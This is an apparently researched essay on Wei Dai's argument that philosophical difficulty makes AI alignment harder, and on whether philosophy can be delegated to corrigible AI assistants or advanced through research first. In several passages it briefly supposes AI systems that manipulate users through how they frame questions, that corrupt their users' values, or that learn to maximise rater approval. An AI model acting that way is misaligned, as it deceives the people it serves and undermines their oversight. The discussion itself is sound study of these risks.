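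One commenter replied that questions tend to leave philosophy once people make real progress on them, as the question of whether matter consists of atoms did. Another suggested that philosophy accumulates knowledge about arguments even if it never settles which theory is true. For example, philosophers know which objections each theory of mind faces and which versions of the theory avoid them. The second commenter expected AI to become superhuman at this work, because most of it consists of trying a huge number of combinations.

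Mapping objections is the most promising kind of philosophical work for AI, since people can check the map one piece at a time. But the experiments suggest that AI won't automatically do it well. Trained philosophers rejected two-thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's counterexamples. At that rate, a map with a million entries would contain a great many mistakes, and people could not check every entry. Even a complete map would not settle what to do. Someone deciding whether to switch off a program that might be conscious could learn from it every objection to every theory of consciousness, and would still have to choose between the theories.

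## Whether to build AI first and let it help with philosophy

Some of Dai's critics favour delegation, which means building capable AI first and using it to answer the philosophical questions. They would be happy with an AI that lays out the objections and leaves the choice to people. If delegation works, the difficulty of philosophy is only a weak reason to slow AI down, and philosophers who start now will mostly be doing work that AI will soon do faster.

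### An assistant without opinions

Elliott Thornley was the philosopher who told Dai that he was optimistic about waiting for AI assistants. He thinks developers should, and probably will, aim for corrigible assistants that have no philosophical views they want to act on, so he doubts that philosophical difficulty makes alignment much harder. Such an assistant would answer a philosophical question by laying out the possible views for people to judge. It would explain why the views exclude each other and why there are no others. It would also give the most serious objections to each view, the replies to those objections, the objections to those replies, and so on.

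Thornley expects this to greatly speed up philosophy. A human philosopher can spend a whole career on one small part of the map. People also make mistakes, so later philosophers can't fully rely on the parts earlier ones finished. And checking a philosophical argument takes almost as long as coming up with it.

Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, went further in an interview with Robert Wiblin, arguing that the only safe design is an AI that defers entirely to its human operators and has no views about how the world should be.

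Thornley's proposal is attractive because it seems to require little of the AI. An assistant that lists objections doesn't have to know which ones succeed. If people suspect it has left something out, they can ask another company's assistant to look for it. Philosophy also doesn't need experiments. Bentham's Bulldog points out that nobody has to run one to solve Newcomb's problem, so progress could be quick once there are many capable AI systems.

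AI could supply far more philosophical labour than humans. Twenty philosophers working for five years would put in 100 working years. A thousand copies of an AI, running around the clock for three months, would put in about 1,100. Even if the philosophers achieved ten times as much per hour, the AI copies would still achieve more in total. AI is also already somewhat useful to philosophers. Will MacAskill's interview with Wiblin covers how "absurdly useful" ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy.

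### How big the map gets

Dai doubted that people could use such a map. He replied that the tree of arguments grows exponentially, and that nobody knows how deep or wide it has to be before it settles a question. If every claim attracts $b$ objections or replies, a tree with $d$ levels below the original claim contains

$$b + b^2 + \cdots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1} - b}{b - 1}$$

items. The table gives the reading time for one claim at ten minutes per item, with 2,000 hours in a working year.

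| Levels | Items at five per claim | Reading time | Items at two per claim | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 780 | 3 weeks | 30 | 5 hours |
| 6 | 19,530 | 1.6 years | 126 | 21 hours |
| 8 | 488,280 | 41 years | 510 | 2 weeks |

Forty-one people could read the largest tree in a year by dividing it up, but each would read about 2 percent of it and depend on the others for the rest.

Pruning the tree would help a lot, since many objections are bad or repeat one another. If the assistant drops three of every five, one person can read all eight levels in two weeks. But dropping an objection means judging that it doesn't matter. If the assistant recognises an important step 95 percent of the time, an eight-step argument survives with probability $0.95^8$, or 66 percent, so about a third of the important arguments of that length never reach the reader in full. The reader has no way of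 noticing, and a rival assistant that learned philosophy from the same books may drop the same arguments. So the assistant still needs good philosophical judgment to prune the tree to a readable size.

The AI's list of objections may also be poor to begin with. Thornley wonders why models' skill in mathematics hasn't carried over better to formal philosophy. He guesses that one cause is that it's hard to reward models automatically for correct philosophical answers. Another may be that their training text contains little bad mathematical reasoning but a huge amount of bad philosophical reasoning.

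Dai's other objection, which would apply even to a perfect map, is that philosophers who have read the same literature on a problem often reach different conclusions. For example, the total view in population ethics implies the repugnant conclusion. Defenders of the view can reply that nobody can imagine such huge populations, so our horror at the conclusion is no evidence against it. Critics can answer that they feel the same horror when the numbers are small enough to imagine. Two people who know all these arguments, and agree that there are no others, will still disagree about the total view if one trusts the horror and the other doesn't. Adding more detail to the map won't help. Thornley himself told Dai that in population ethics and decision theory there are proofs that every possible answer has some unpleasant implication, and that different philosophers accept different implications.

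The map would still be worth having. A good one would end the many disputes that rest on a misunderstanding or on an objection somebody answered decades ago, and would show the remaining disputants where they disagree. The people who rated critiques for Cooper and colleagues settled nearly all their large disagreements in a few hours of discussion, so readers may well agree about most individual steps. But the assistant has to present the steps in some order, and in the trolley experiments the order of the cases changed philosophers' verdicts. To limit this effect, the assistant could vary the order between readers and report how far their conclusions diverged.

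Dai also expects many people to be tempted to skip the reading and ask the AI for the answer. The temptation will be strongest if AI is speeding up technology and raising new philosophical questions faster than anyone can read about them.

### Building a better judge

If people end up relying on the AI's judgment anyway, its developers should train that judgment. Bentham's Bulldog describes two ways to do this.

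One approach is an "escalating ladder", in which human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason and developers use the grades to improve them. This should produce systems somewhat better than most philosophers, because it is easier to recognise good philosophy than to write it. For example, most people who can see that Derek Parfit was an outstanding philosopher could not have written his books. The improved systems then grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. At every stage, the graders assess the reasoning and try to ignore whether they agree with the conclusion.

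The ladder depends on each generation recognising work better than its own. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that this ability might fail at some level, though that would be a bit surprising. Early generations already seem unreliable at it. The counterexample experiments suggest that if Claude Opus 4.5 had graded its successor's counterexamples, people would have rejected more than half of those it rewarded. Its developers could have caught this by checking a sample, but with later generations people may no longer be able to tell whether they or the AI is mistaken.

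The graders might also reward a skill that doesn't lead to the truth. The ideal Kantian may be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than the ideal utilitarian, and a ladder could produce either. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several systems and trusting them where they converge. How much their agreement is worth depends on whether they are independent. If five systems each have a 70 percent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question and reach their answers independently, then when all five agree they are right with probability

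$$\frac{0.7^5}{0.7^5 + 0.3^5} \approx 0.99.$$

If all five got their answer from the same source, their agreement leaves the probability at 0.7. Systems that learned from the same philosophical literature are probably somewhere in between.

The other plan comes from Carl Shulman, and Bentham's Bulldog calls it arguably the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent AI systems to follow different rules of reasoning. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another might follow simple general principles even when they clash with those intuitions. Developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, physics and forecasting. Then they would ask the system that did best, or a mixture of the best few, the philosophical questions.

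This approach uses questions with known answers to choose a reasoner for questions whose answers are unknown. Shulman has told Dai that he expects aligned AI to strengthen the processes that let science correct itself, such as cross-examination and consistency tests, and to make them easy enough to apply to every question, including philosophical ones. He expects people's beliefs to converge strongly as a result.

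The plan could fail if success on checkable questions doesn't depend on the rules that matter in ethics. Suppose one system treats our horror at the total view's implications as strong evidence against that view, and another treats it as no evidence. Both could predict elections and prove theorems equally well, because neither task depends on how much that horror counts as evidence. They would then get the same score on the test, and the developers would still have to choose between them. Very capable systems make this problem worse, since they may all answer nearly every checkable question correctly. Bentham's Bulldog recognises that wrong starting intuitions could defeat this plan too, but thinks superintelligent systems might at least lack some human biases, such as our failure to grasp very large numbers.

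Shulman's plan also can't start until someone builds several superintelligent systems that can be trusted to follow the rules they were given, whereas the ladder could start now, with human philosophers as graders.

### Doing philosophy the way people would

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith sees philosophy partly as the way people decide how their concepts apply to unfamiliar cases, such as whether their moral practices permit medical experiments on pigs. There may be no objectively correct way for an AI to do this, but people may still want it done their way, even if they can't say what their way is. Teaching an AI to do it may therefore be more like bringing someone up in a culture than teaching them mathematics. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

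An AI has to be both capable of this kind of reasoning and disposed to use it. Carlsmith thinks the capability will probably come by default eventually, because a superintelligent system would know better than we do how we would extend our concepts. He sees the main difficulty as getting the system to reason this way rather than another. Dai seriously worries about capability too. Carlsmith's argument is convincing for systems that surpass humans at everything, since they surpass us at philosophy by definition. It gives little reassurance about earlier systems that are better than us at most things but worse at philosophy, and Carlsmith accepts that the timing could matter.

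Carlsmith also thinks people can leave most of the philosophy until later. A good future probably requires right answers about consciousness, ethics and decision theory, but nobody has to know them now, or even know how to find them. People often get philosophical questions wrong, and the mistakes are catastrophic only if they put us permanently on the wrong path. We also don't need subtle philosophy to see that an AI should not kill people or lie about its motives. So he suggests building AI systems that avoid such obviously dangerous behaviour, and then using them to work out how to handle the delicate questions.

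Manipulation is his main exception. An advanced AI will be very good at predicting how people respond to what it tells them. Suppose it wants to know whether a way of presenting evidence would be manipulative, and it can foresee that its user will say no if asked one way and yes if asked another. It can't leave the decision to the user, because its choice of how to ask determines the answer. People will be working with such systems while they try to solve the remaining problems, so the systems need to understand manipulation well from the start.

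To work on this, Carlsmith proposes collecting first-rate examples of people applying a principle to a new case in real life, since most academic papers contain more theoretical arguments. He also suggests letting AI systems reflect on their own principles in a safely contained setting, and using tools that show how the systems reached a conclusion. He thinks researchers could make real progress on this now.

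Dai argued in a comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that the essay understates the difficulties. Human feedback is slow and expensive, and if an AI much smarter than its raters learns to maximise their approval, that approval stops being a safe guide. He also objected that there is no single human way of doing philosophy to copy. Developers would have to impose their own tradition on everyone else or somehow get the AI to reproduce the whole range of human traditions, and he found neither acceptable. Carlsmith compares this problem in the essay with the question of whose wishes an aligned AI should follow, and leaves it open. Philosophers disagree even about basic method, and another reader urged Carlsmith not to build in reflective equilibrium, the common practice of adjusting principles and intuitions until they fit together, because some philosophers think it is a mistake.

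### Why start before the help arrives

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was drafting a newsletter summary of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* when he asked Dai why people should start on metaphilosophy early rather than wait. If people could solve it now, he argued, a corrigible AI should only make it easier.

Dai answered that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. If people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, AI probably won't help much with it, especially compared with how much AI will speed up technology.

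Shah thought this answer could mean two things. Dai might mean that metaphilosophy is too hard for AI to help with. But then AI won't be able to help whether or not anyone works on the problem today, so this is no reason to start. Or Dai might mean that AI won't be able to help because nobody worked on the problem beforehand. Shah thought this was false and saw hardly any argument for it. The best he could think of was that an AI might infer from our neglect that we don't care about metaphilosophy, but we could tell it that we do.

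Dai gave a better argument later in the exchange. He asked how people who had not solved metaphilosophy would know whether an AI that seemed to be helping them was leading them astray. Early work could therefore be valuable because it would let people check the AI's help. A large collection of arguments whose strengths and weaknesses careful readers have already agreed on would be useful for this, and it would take time to build. This is a good reason to prepare, although the preparation is much more modest than solving metaphilosophy.

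Dai also wanted a head start because of value corruption, and he described two technical defences. Researchers could understand philosophy well enough to build an AI that distinguishes good arguments from merely persuasive ones, or they could build a "hybrid" AI that relies partly on an idealised model of its users and might later be able to undo damage to the real users' values. If an ordinary corrigible assistant corrupts its users' values before anyone switches to such a design, he expects the damage to remain. Shah replied that a corrigible assistant could help develop a theory of value corruption and postpone any question that might corrupt its users until the theory was ready. That would work if the assistant could already recognise those questions.

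### Whether AI widens the gap

Shah also questioned whether AI would worsen the imbalance between technology and philosophy. Technology already advances faster than philosophy, so Dai has to show that AI would make the gap grow faster than it would without AI, not just that technology will still advance faster after AI arrives.

Suppose a dangerous technology would take $Y$ years to develop without AI, and AI makes technological progress $a$ times faster and philosophical progress $b$ times faster. The technology then arrives after $Y/a$ years, and by that time philosophers have made

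$$Y \cdot \frac{b}{a}$$

years' worth of progress at today's pace. If a technology is a century away and AI speeds up both kinds of progress twentyfold, it arrives in five years, after a full century's worth of philosophy. If AI speeds up philosophy only fivefold, people will have just 25 years' worth. If it speeds up philosophy more than technology, they will be better prepared than they would have been without AI.

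Even when $a$ and $b$ are equal, some processes don't speed up. Voters, judges and legislators would have five years to absorb a century of philosophy, and people may need more than five years to get used to a new moral idea. This is a reason to slow down even if AI is good at philosophy.

Dai expected $b$ to be smaller than $a$ for several reasons. Scientists and engineers have published far more than philosophers and can test their ideas against the world, so developers can train AI much harder in science and engineering without it going wrong. Developers may also spend more on technical ability because customers will pay more for it. Shah replied that society already puts more effort into technology, so this would only continue the status quo. In a separate discussion, Dai pointed out that AI had so far helped most, or earliest, with activities that people understand well mathematically,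 such as chess and scientific computation.

Shah thought that AI systems would probably have roughly the same mix of abilities as humans, because the process that produces them seemed likely to be somewhat similar to the one that produced humans. He thought philosophical ability might even improve more than other abilities, since humans are only just capable of philosophy and other animals can't do it at all, so there may be more room for improvement. He called these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong, and he removed his optimism about corrigible AI from the newsletter because he had no good arguments for it.

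The rapid rise in mathematics scores since then, with nothing comparable in philosophy, gives Dai some support. But mathematics is an unusual case because mathematicians, like philosophers, rarely have to wait for an experiment. A new drug still has to go through years of trials, however clever its inventor. Dai himself later wrote that AI might speed up philosophy and strategic thinking much more than science and technology for this reason. That offers little reassurance about many of the technologies that raise the hardest philosophical questions, such as persuasive AI and digital minds that can copy themselves, because they are software, which developers can test quickly.

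### Whether the help would come in time

Delegating philosophy to AI also works only if useful help arrives before anyone makes an irreversible decision that depends on it, and if the decision-makers ask for that help and follow it.

One alignment researcher told Dai that there would probably be enough time. He rejected the argument that the builders of advanced AI would have to lock in answers to a wide range of philosophical questions when they built it. He tentatively expected philosophical errors to do only modest damage over the next "subjective century", though AI may fit that century's worth of thought and change into a few calendar years.

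Different decisions will come at different times. Carlsmith says that locking in the wrong answer to early decisions about settling space and governing the world after advanced AI could be catastrophic, and he hopes that some of these decisions can wait for better AI. The problem of manipulation can't wait, and perhaps decision theory can't either, if AI systems with the wrong theory handle conflicts and negotiations on our behalf. In his comments on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai asked what would happen if AI systems became better than humans at most things but still lagged in philosophy. He thought it would then seem too late to stop. He later saw one narrow way out, which is that the systems themselves might realise they are bad at philosophy and understand what follows from that.

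It also matters who controls the assistants. In the exchange under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai assumed that companies would compete to give users what they want, so users would have to care about philosophy and be cautious. If the AI instead obeyed its overseers or their companies, they would have tremendous power, which would corrupt them in its own way. Shah agreed that this was a problem, but hoped that most of the power would lie with the overseers and that broader governance would stop users from seriously harming anyone else. The problem arises for any corrigible AI, because the more faithfully it obeys, the more the outcome depends on whoever gives the orders.

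In a comment on *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a reader told Dai that the AI labs would not take a solution to metaethics and metaphilosophy even if someone handed it to them. Dai was also very worried about this, but he doubted the commenter's proposal to spread control of AI more widely. He asked whether the average person was any more likely than the head of a lab to care about metaphilosophy. If the commenter is right, doing the research first has the same problem as leaving it to AI, because a lab that ignores human philosophers can just as easily ignore its own AI.

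Thornley thinks explaining these problems to decision-makers is valuable, mainly because it makes them more likely to use future AI to solve the problems. He doubts that philosophical problems will make them slow down because, as he told Dai, there is a big chance that the world would press ahead even if nobody had solved the technical problems of alignment, such as making sure that an AI lets people shut it down. This is also a reason to doubt delegation, since people who won't wait until they can reliably shut an AI down are unlikely to wait for an answer about population ethics.

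Other critics would hand the decisions over to AI entirely. One told Dai that today's models already reason better about philosophy than many of the people who will be in charge, since those people fall far short of the best human philosophers. That may be true, but Dai pointed out that AI systems could give very different answers to different people. If leaders each consult a system that their own company or government trained, each may get expert support for what they already wanted to do.

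Dai said that if there were no way to pause AI development, he would give high priority to having AI work on strategic advice. A good adviser could tell people which questions they should ask, including philosophical ones they had overlooked. He admitted that leaders might not think to ask for such advice, or trust it if they got it.

Delegating philosophy to AI works only if the AI can give good philosophical help, the help arrives in time, the people in charge ask for it, and they follow it. If each of these four steps has an 80 percent chance of happening, given the earlier ones, the plan has a 41 percent chance of working. These figures are only illustrative, but someone can be fairly confident about every step and still expect the plan to fail.

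Slowing all AI development would not necessarily improve those odds. It would delay the philosophical help along with the dangerous capabilities, so the help might still come too late. To change the order of events, people would have to delay the irreversible decisions by more than they delay the help, or speed up AI's progress in philosophy relative to its other abilities.

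## Whether philosophy research could make enough progress in time

People could also try to get some of the philosophy done before the AI arrives. Funding this would be cheap compared with slowing down an industry, but it would help only if philosophers can make useful progress in the years available, and their record is not encouraging.

### How far philosophers agree

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers accepts that philosophy makes progress and asks why it doesn't make more. He measures progress by how far a community of experts has moved towards agreeing on the right answers. By this measure, he argues, philosophers have done much worse on their big questions than mathematicians and natural scientists have on theirs. Philosophy's big questions include how the mind relates to the body, what the basic principles of morality are, and whether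 we have free will. He counts the questions that were big at the start of a period, because a question that everyone now agrees about would no longer be on today's list.

Two old lists of problems illustrate the gap between progress in mathematics and in philosophy. In 1900 David Hilbert published 23 problems for mathematicians, who have since clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven more. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912. According to Chalmers, philosophers have reached universal agreement on none of Russell's problems and have come close on almost none. The lists are not equally hard, because Hilbert was choosing targets for research while Russell was introducing general readers to some of the oldest questions in philosophy, but the difference in progress is still large.

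For current opinion, Chalmers uses a 2009 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. The survey collected answers from 3,226 people, including students, but Chalmers relies on the 931 who belonged to 99 leading departments, about 47 percent of those invited. They answered 30 questions, each with two to four options. Only one view, that the external world exists and we can know about it, had more than 80 percent support. On 23 questions, the most popular view had less than 60 percent.

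The organisers repeated the survey in 2020 with 100 questions and a wider group, and 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers they invited completed it. Advanced AI could make some of the questions urgent. The table shows the share of philosophers who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

| Question | Most popular answers in 2020 |
|---|---|
| What to do in Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes 39%, take one box 31% |
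| Which general theory of ethics is right | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| What happens to someone whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation | They die 54%, they survive 28% |
| Whether some future AI systems will be conscious | Yes 39%, no 27% |

The organisers measured change by comparing the 2009 answers with those of 648 philosophers from similar departments in 2020. The largest shift was a 7.5-point fall in support for the view that the standard for "knowing" something is the same in every context. Philosophers who took part both times changed even less, with most answers moving by under 2 points.

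A view held by half of all philosophers would take 44 years to reach 80 percent support if it gained 7.5 points every eleven years, the pace of the fastest-moving answer in the survey. Most of the philosophers surveyed had no deadline and were not trying to reach agreement. The survey shows how little opinion moves in an ordinary decade, which is the right comparison for a funder who plans to pay for more ordinary philosophy.

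*Are Philosophers Absurd?*, a paper from January 2026, observes that the output of professional philosophy has grown over a long period without bringing convergence on the big questions. It also suggests that progress may happen in small research communities rather than across the whole profession, and that such communities may in some sense have already answered many big questions. An AI company would then have to work out which community to believe. Dellsen, Lawler and Norton, in *How Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?*, similarly distinguish between making progress and being able to tell that someone has made it. Philosophers may care mainly about making progress, but a developer who has to choose an answer also needs to be able to recognize it.

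### Problems that philosophers have solved

Daniel Stoljar, in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, argues that philosophers have solved reasonably many problems and should expect to solve more.

One of his examples is Descartes's argument that the mind is not physical. Descartes identified matter with extension in space, which he thought he understood clearly enough through geometry to see that thought was something else. After his death, scientists and philosophers came to see matter as whatever fills space, not as space itself. The argument then no longer worked, because what fills space was an open question and nobody could claim to understand matter well enough to rule out that it thinks.

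Stoljar says much the same about David Hume's problem of induction. Hume argued that observing only green emeralds never makes it rational to conclude that all emeralds are green. He assumed that evidence must logically guarantee a conclusion to support it. Almost all philosophers now reject this assumption, because evidence can make a conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. In both cases, people faced three claims that could not all be true, and they resolved the conflict by giving up one about the limits of truth or reasonable belief.

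Stoljar argues that philosophers' continuing disagreement about consciousness and matter doesn't show a lack of progress, because they are arguing about a new question on an old topic. Similarly, a historian who discovers that the First World War caused the Second has made progress, even though someone can then ask what caused the First.

This is a good answer to people who think philosophy never makes progress. It helps less with AI, because developers need answers to the new questions. Knowing why Descartes's argument fails doesn't tell them whether a program can suffer. The timescale is also discouraging, since Hume published his argument in 1739 and Stoljar credits twentieth-century commentators with pointing out the faulty assumption.

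Among philosophers surveyed in 2020, 47 percent said philosophy had made a little progress, 42 percent said a lot, and 4 percent said none.

### What an impossibility theorem settles

Chalmers thinks philosophers disagree partly because, when one of them argues for a surprising conclusion, an opponent can usually deny a premise without much embarrassment. Both sides learn from the argument what their views commit them to, but they go on disagreeing in a more sophisticated way.

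Population ethics is a good example, because philosophers there have actual proofs and still disagree. The simplest proof is a variant of Derek Parfit's "mere addition paradox". Consider three worlds:

- **A** has a billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each.
- **B** has the same billion people at 101, plus a trillion others at 1.
- **C** has the same 1.001 trillion people as B, all at 2.

B seems better than A, because everyone in A gains and the additional people are glad to be alive. C seems better than B, because total wellbeing rises from 1.101 trillion to 2.002 trillion and is shared equally. If B is better than A and C is better than B, then C should be better than A. But everyone in C has a life barely worth living, so this is the repugnant conclusion.

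Anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion that C is better than A has to reject one of the steps. On the critical-level view with a critical level of 2, B is worse than A. Its value is $-9.01 \times 10^{11}$, far below A's, even though B is better for everyone in A and the newcomers have lives worth living. Others deny that C is better than B, because the original billion lose so much. A few philosophers deny that C must be better than A if C is better than B and B is better than A. Defenders of the total view accept that C is better than A.

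An impossibility theorem like this is progress. It covers every theory on which the steps hold, including theories nobody has thought of yet, so a funder who pays for another twenty years of population ethics should not expect a theory that keeps everything people want. But the theorem doesn't settle what to give up. That depends on which intuitions deserve more trust, which is a question for metaphilosophy. The example therefore supports Dai's idea of studying the method first. It also suggests that the method will be hard to find, since any rule for weighing intuitions may itself have unwelcome consequences. Thornley suspects that many other philosophical questions have no painless answers either.

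Thornley also gives the example of Parfit, who spent decades on *On What Matters*, trying to settle the central questions of ethics and metaethics. Parfit tried hard to persuade other philosophers, but very few agreed with him. Thornley blames differences in basic intuitions. For example, the philosopher Bernard Williams did not have the concept of a reason that Parfit was using, and Parfit could do nothing to give it to him.

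Parfit's failure is informative because he had the talent, time and determination that a funder would hope to buy. But it is only one case, and he attempted the hardest version of the task, persuading experts who had already made up their minds. Chalmers notes that arguments can move people more when they start undecided, as many AI developers and officials presumably are about population ethics. A single philosopher can also make progress without winning agreement, as Parfit did by discovering the problems that population ethics largely grew out of.

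### Why there isn't more progress

Chalmers considers seven explanations for the lack of convergence and thinks all of them may be partly right. These explanations matter to a funder because they suggest different remedies.

If philosophers often talk past each other, careful work on definitions could end some disputes without much funding. If the profession rewards disagreement, a funder could pay groups to look for agreement instead. But if evolution left human minds badly suited to philosophy, hiring more human philosophers will achieve little, and waiting for AI to do the work looks better. If there are no objective truths in a subject such as ethics, research can only help people work out their own values.

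Another explanation is that subjects such as physics and psychology were once part of philosophy, and their successes stopped counting as philosophical progress when they became separate fields. Chalmers thinks this explanation is only partial, since psychologists, for example, have not settled how the mind relates to the body.

Chalmers leaves open whether humans can answer the big questions at all. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen doubts it, because the lack of progress suggests to him that we are not far above the level of intelligence that philosophy requires. It would be a strange coincidence if we were just barely at that level, so he concludes that we are probably below it. Chalmers replies that the coincidence would not be so strange, since we seem to be just barely clever enough for a vast range of questions in science and mathematics. He adds that if van Inwagen is right, people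 might build machines intelligent enough to build still more intelligent ones, which could answer the questions. This would support delegating philosophy to machines, but only if people can recognise the right answers.

### Whether there is a method to find

A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* doubted that anyone can work on metaphilosophy. The commenter argued that the concept is so broad that thinking hard enough about any problem leads to it, and that a category containing everything is usually a sign of confusion. The commenter added that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. The commenter expected to learn more about philosophy by building a company, because people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they keep testing themselves against reality.

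Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had ever cleared up this way. But he agreed there might be no correct method, and he wished more people were studying that possibility.

Another reader thought the lack of a correct method would make the work more urgent. If there is a correct method, a capable AI might discover it even from a poor starting point. If there isn't, the AI may keep whatever method its training gave it, even if people wouldn't endorse that method. The reader concluded that people need to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they hand questions to systems cleverer than themselves. The commenter who had raised the objection accepted that this was reasonable, but thought people would first need better global coordination, and more time to achieve it.

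The reply is persuasive to anyone who cares how the future goes by their own standards. But it changes the task from discovering a method to choosing one, and philosophers disagree about that too, so a company that asked them how its AI should reason would get conflicting answers. In the 2020 survey, 71 percent of respondents accepted conceptual analysis, the attempt to say exactly what a concept means, as one of the most useful or important methods. Half accepted methods based on intuition, while 29 percent rejected them. For experiments on people's philosophical judgments, 33 percent were in favour and 36 percent against.

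The complaint about breadth has a more practical answer, which is to define a smaller problem. Thane Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, thinks the lack of a workable definition is the main obstacle both to expanding philosophical research and to automating it. He proposes that the core of philosophical reasoning is finding concepts that divide a confusing subject into parts that people can study separately. If $L_1, L_2, \ldots$ are the detailed facts and $H$ is a good set of concepts, then

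$$P(L_i \mid H, \text{all the other } L_j) \approx P(L_i \mid H).$$

Once you know $H$, you can learn almost nothing about one case from the remaining details of another. For example, the concept of a tree captures what individual trees have in common, such as their typical shapes and materials. Once you know these, counting the leaves on one tree won't help you predict the number on the next.

Researchers can criticise and improve a proposal like this, so metaphilosophy is not too vague to work on. The definition fits how physics and chemistry emerged from philosophy. It fits ethics less well, because people would still disagree about worlds A, B and C even if they all described them with the same concepts.

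### How few people are trying

When Dai wrote *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* in 2023, he thought almost nobody else was interested in metaphilosophy or in making AI philosophically competent. He had listened to all the recent podcasts on AI risk he could find, and nobody had mentioned the subject.

He also described the positions of four people he knew, mostly from private conversations. Person A was fairly confident that the first developer of human-level AI would get a big lead. If that developer's AI was aligned, it could soon create software copies of human minds and leave the philosophy to them. Person B expected philosophical competence to be fairly easy to achieve and had an idea for how to do it, but was too busy to publish the idea. Person C kept metaphilosophy in the back of their mind while working on other safety problems. Person D considered it important and too neglected,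 but was better suited to work on alignment.

Only two of the four acquaintances, A and B, thought someone already had a solution, though four people are a tiny sample. D agreed with Dai but still left the work to others. That can be a sensible choice for each person, but if everyone makes it, nobody does the work. Dai considered starting a prize or grant programme with his own money but was not inclined to, partly because he was unsure of getting any return and worried that paying people to take an interest would send the wrong signal.

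Work in this area has increased. In 2024 an essay competition on the automation of wisdom and philosophy attracted research proposals, and Ruthenis's essay was among the winners. Forethought publishes research and interviews on how AI might handle philosophy. In 2025 Thornley told Dai that at least a few philosophers were working on alignment at Anthropic.

Dai did not find this reassuring. He complained that alignment teams at AI companies still had almost no oversight from professional philosophers, and compared this to building a particle collider with engineers but no physicists. He suspected that companies might avoid philosophers because of how bioethics had turned out, citing bans on trials that would have deliberately infected volunteers with COVID. In 2026 Michael Dickens, who has written about how to prioritise work on AI risk, knew of nobody working full time on steering superintelligent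 AI towards solving philosophy.

Thornley pointed out that academic philosophers already study many of the questions on Dai's list, including decision theory, infinite ethics and the nature of philosophy itself. Very few of them study how to make a machine reason well about such questions. The neglected area is therefore much smaller than metaphilosophy as a whole, and a new researcher could draw on a large existing literature.

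### What one more researcher is worth

Economists often assume that each additional worker in a field achieves less than the one before. A simple version says that $n$ people make progress of $k \ln n$, where $k$ measures how tractable the problem is. One more person then adds about

$$\frac{k}{n}.$$

A new worker contributes $k/10$ in a field of 10 people and $k/1000$ in a field of 1,000, where $k$ is proportional to the problem's tractability. If the two problems are equally tractable, the new worker contributes 100 times as much in the small field. This advantage disappears if the small field's problem is 100 times less tractable.

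Nobody knows how tractable metaphilosophy is. The field may be small because people tried it and left, which would suggest that progress is hard. Dai, who has stayed with it longer than most, said in 2023 that he wasn't making much progress by himself. But someone working alone has nobody else to find their mistakes, so the second and third researchers in a field could add more than the formula predicts.

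The formula also can't be used to predict whether the field will finish in time. Growing the field from 10 people to 100 adds $k \ln 10$, or about $2.3k$, to its progress, regardless of how much progress the problem requires. Working on metaphilosophy could be the best use of a philosopher's next year even if the problem has almost no chance of being solved within ten years.

### What the money could buy

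The most ambitious option is to fund metaphilosophy itself. Dai hopes for a breakthrough that everybody could accept after extensive review, and that philosophers could then use to speed up every other part of their subject. He doesn't think this is very likely, but he prefers it to working directly on metaethics because far fewer people have tried it, so there may still be an easy discovery to make. He recommends it for people with a very strong comparative advantage in it, so a programme that followed his advice would be small.

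A funder could instead pay for work on particular questions. The evidence from Chalmers and the surveys suggests that this would produce better arguments but few settled answers. Such work could still be useful under a proposal by Dai, in which researchers would design alignment schemes that don't depend on a controversial philosophical view and explain why each scheme would lead to an acceptable outcome under every position that people now find plausible. For example, a scheme should work whether or not there are objective moral facts. To check this, researchers need a good list of positions, and philosophers are much better at listing positions than at agreeing on which one is right. The approach won't work for every decision, because a civilisation that has to choose between worlds A and C can postpone the choice but can't make one that suits every theory.

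AI tools might also help philosophy progress faster. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, argue that such tools could affect philosophy as much as the invention of writing did. These programs would find relevant papers, imitate an opponent, turn arguments into formal logic and trace what a position implies. Clay and Ontiveros count getting closer to the truth as progress, even if philosophers don't reach it, so their prediction could come true even if philosophers settle no big question.

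Max Noichl built a small example for *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, another winner of the 2024 competition. He used language models to read 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI and record which positions each author defended or rejected. The models extracted 6,059 positions, and he arranged the papers on a map that placed supporters and critics of the same argument near each other. He did this alone as a pilot study, so useful tools may take little work to build. Noichl doubted that AI would soon produce interesting philosophy by itself, but he was judging the models of 2024, and he admitted that such predictions tend to age badly.

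Tests of AI's philosophical ability seem likely to give the most benefit for the work involved. Four people each spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing 52 critiques for Cooper and colleagues, or about 30 hours in total. At that rate, discussing 1,000 critiques would take fewer than 600 hours, about four months of work for one person, plus the time to write and rate them. The results would be useful whoever is right about delegation, because they would give people either a reason to rely on AI systems for philosophy or a warning against it. The main danger is that developers train their systems on the tests and produce models that are good at little else.

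Even good research may go unused. One philosopher told Dai that people in AI had little desire for such work, and probably wouldn't let it affect their decisions unless its author also worked hard to meet the right people and convince them to take it seriously. A sensible grant would also fund that work.

### Making the problems legible

Because so few philosophers work on AI safety, Dai now recommends that they first make the hard problems "more legible" to AI researchers, decision-makers and the public. He doesn't necessarily want them to try to solve those problems directly.

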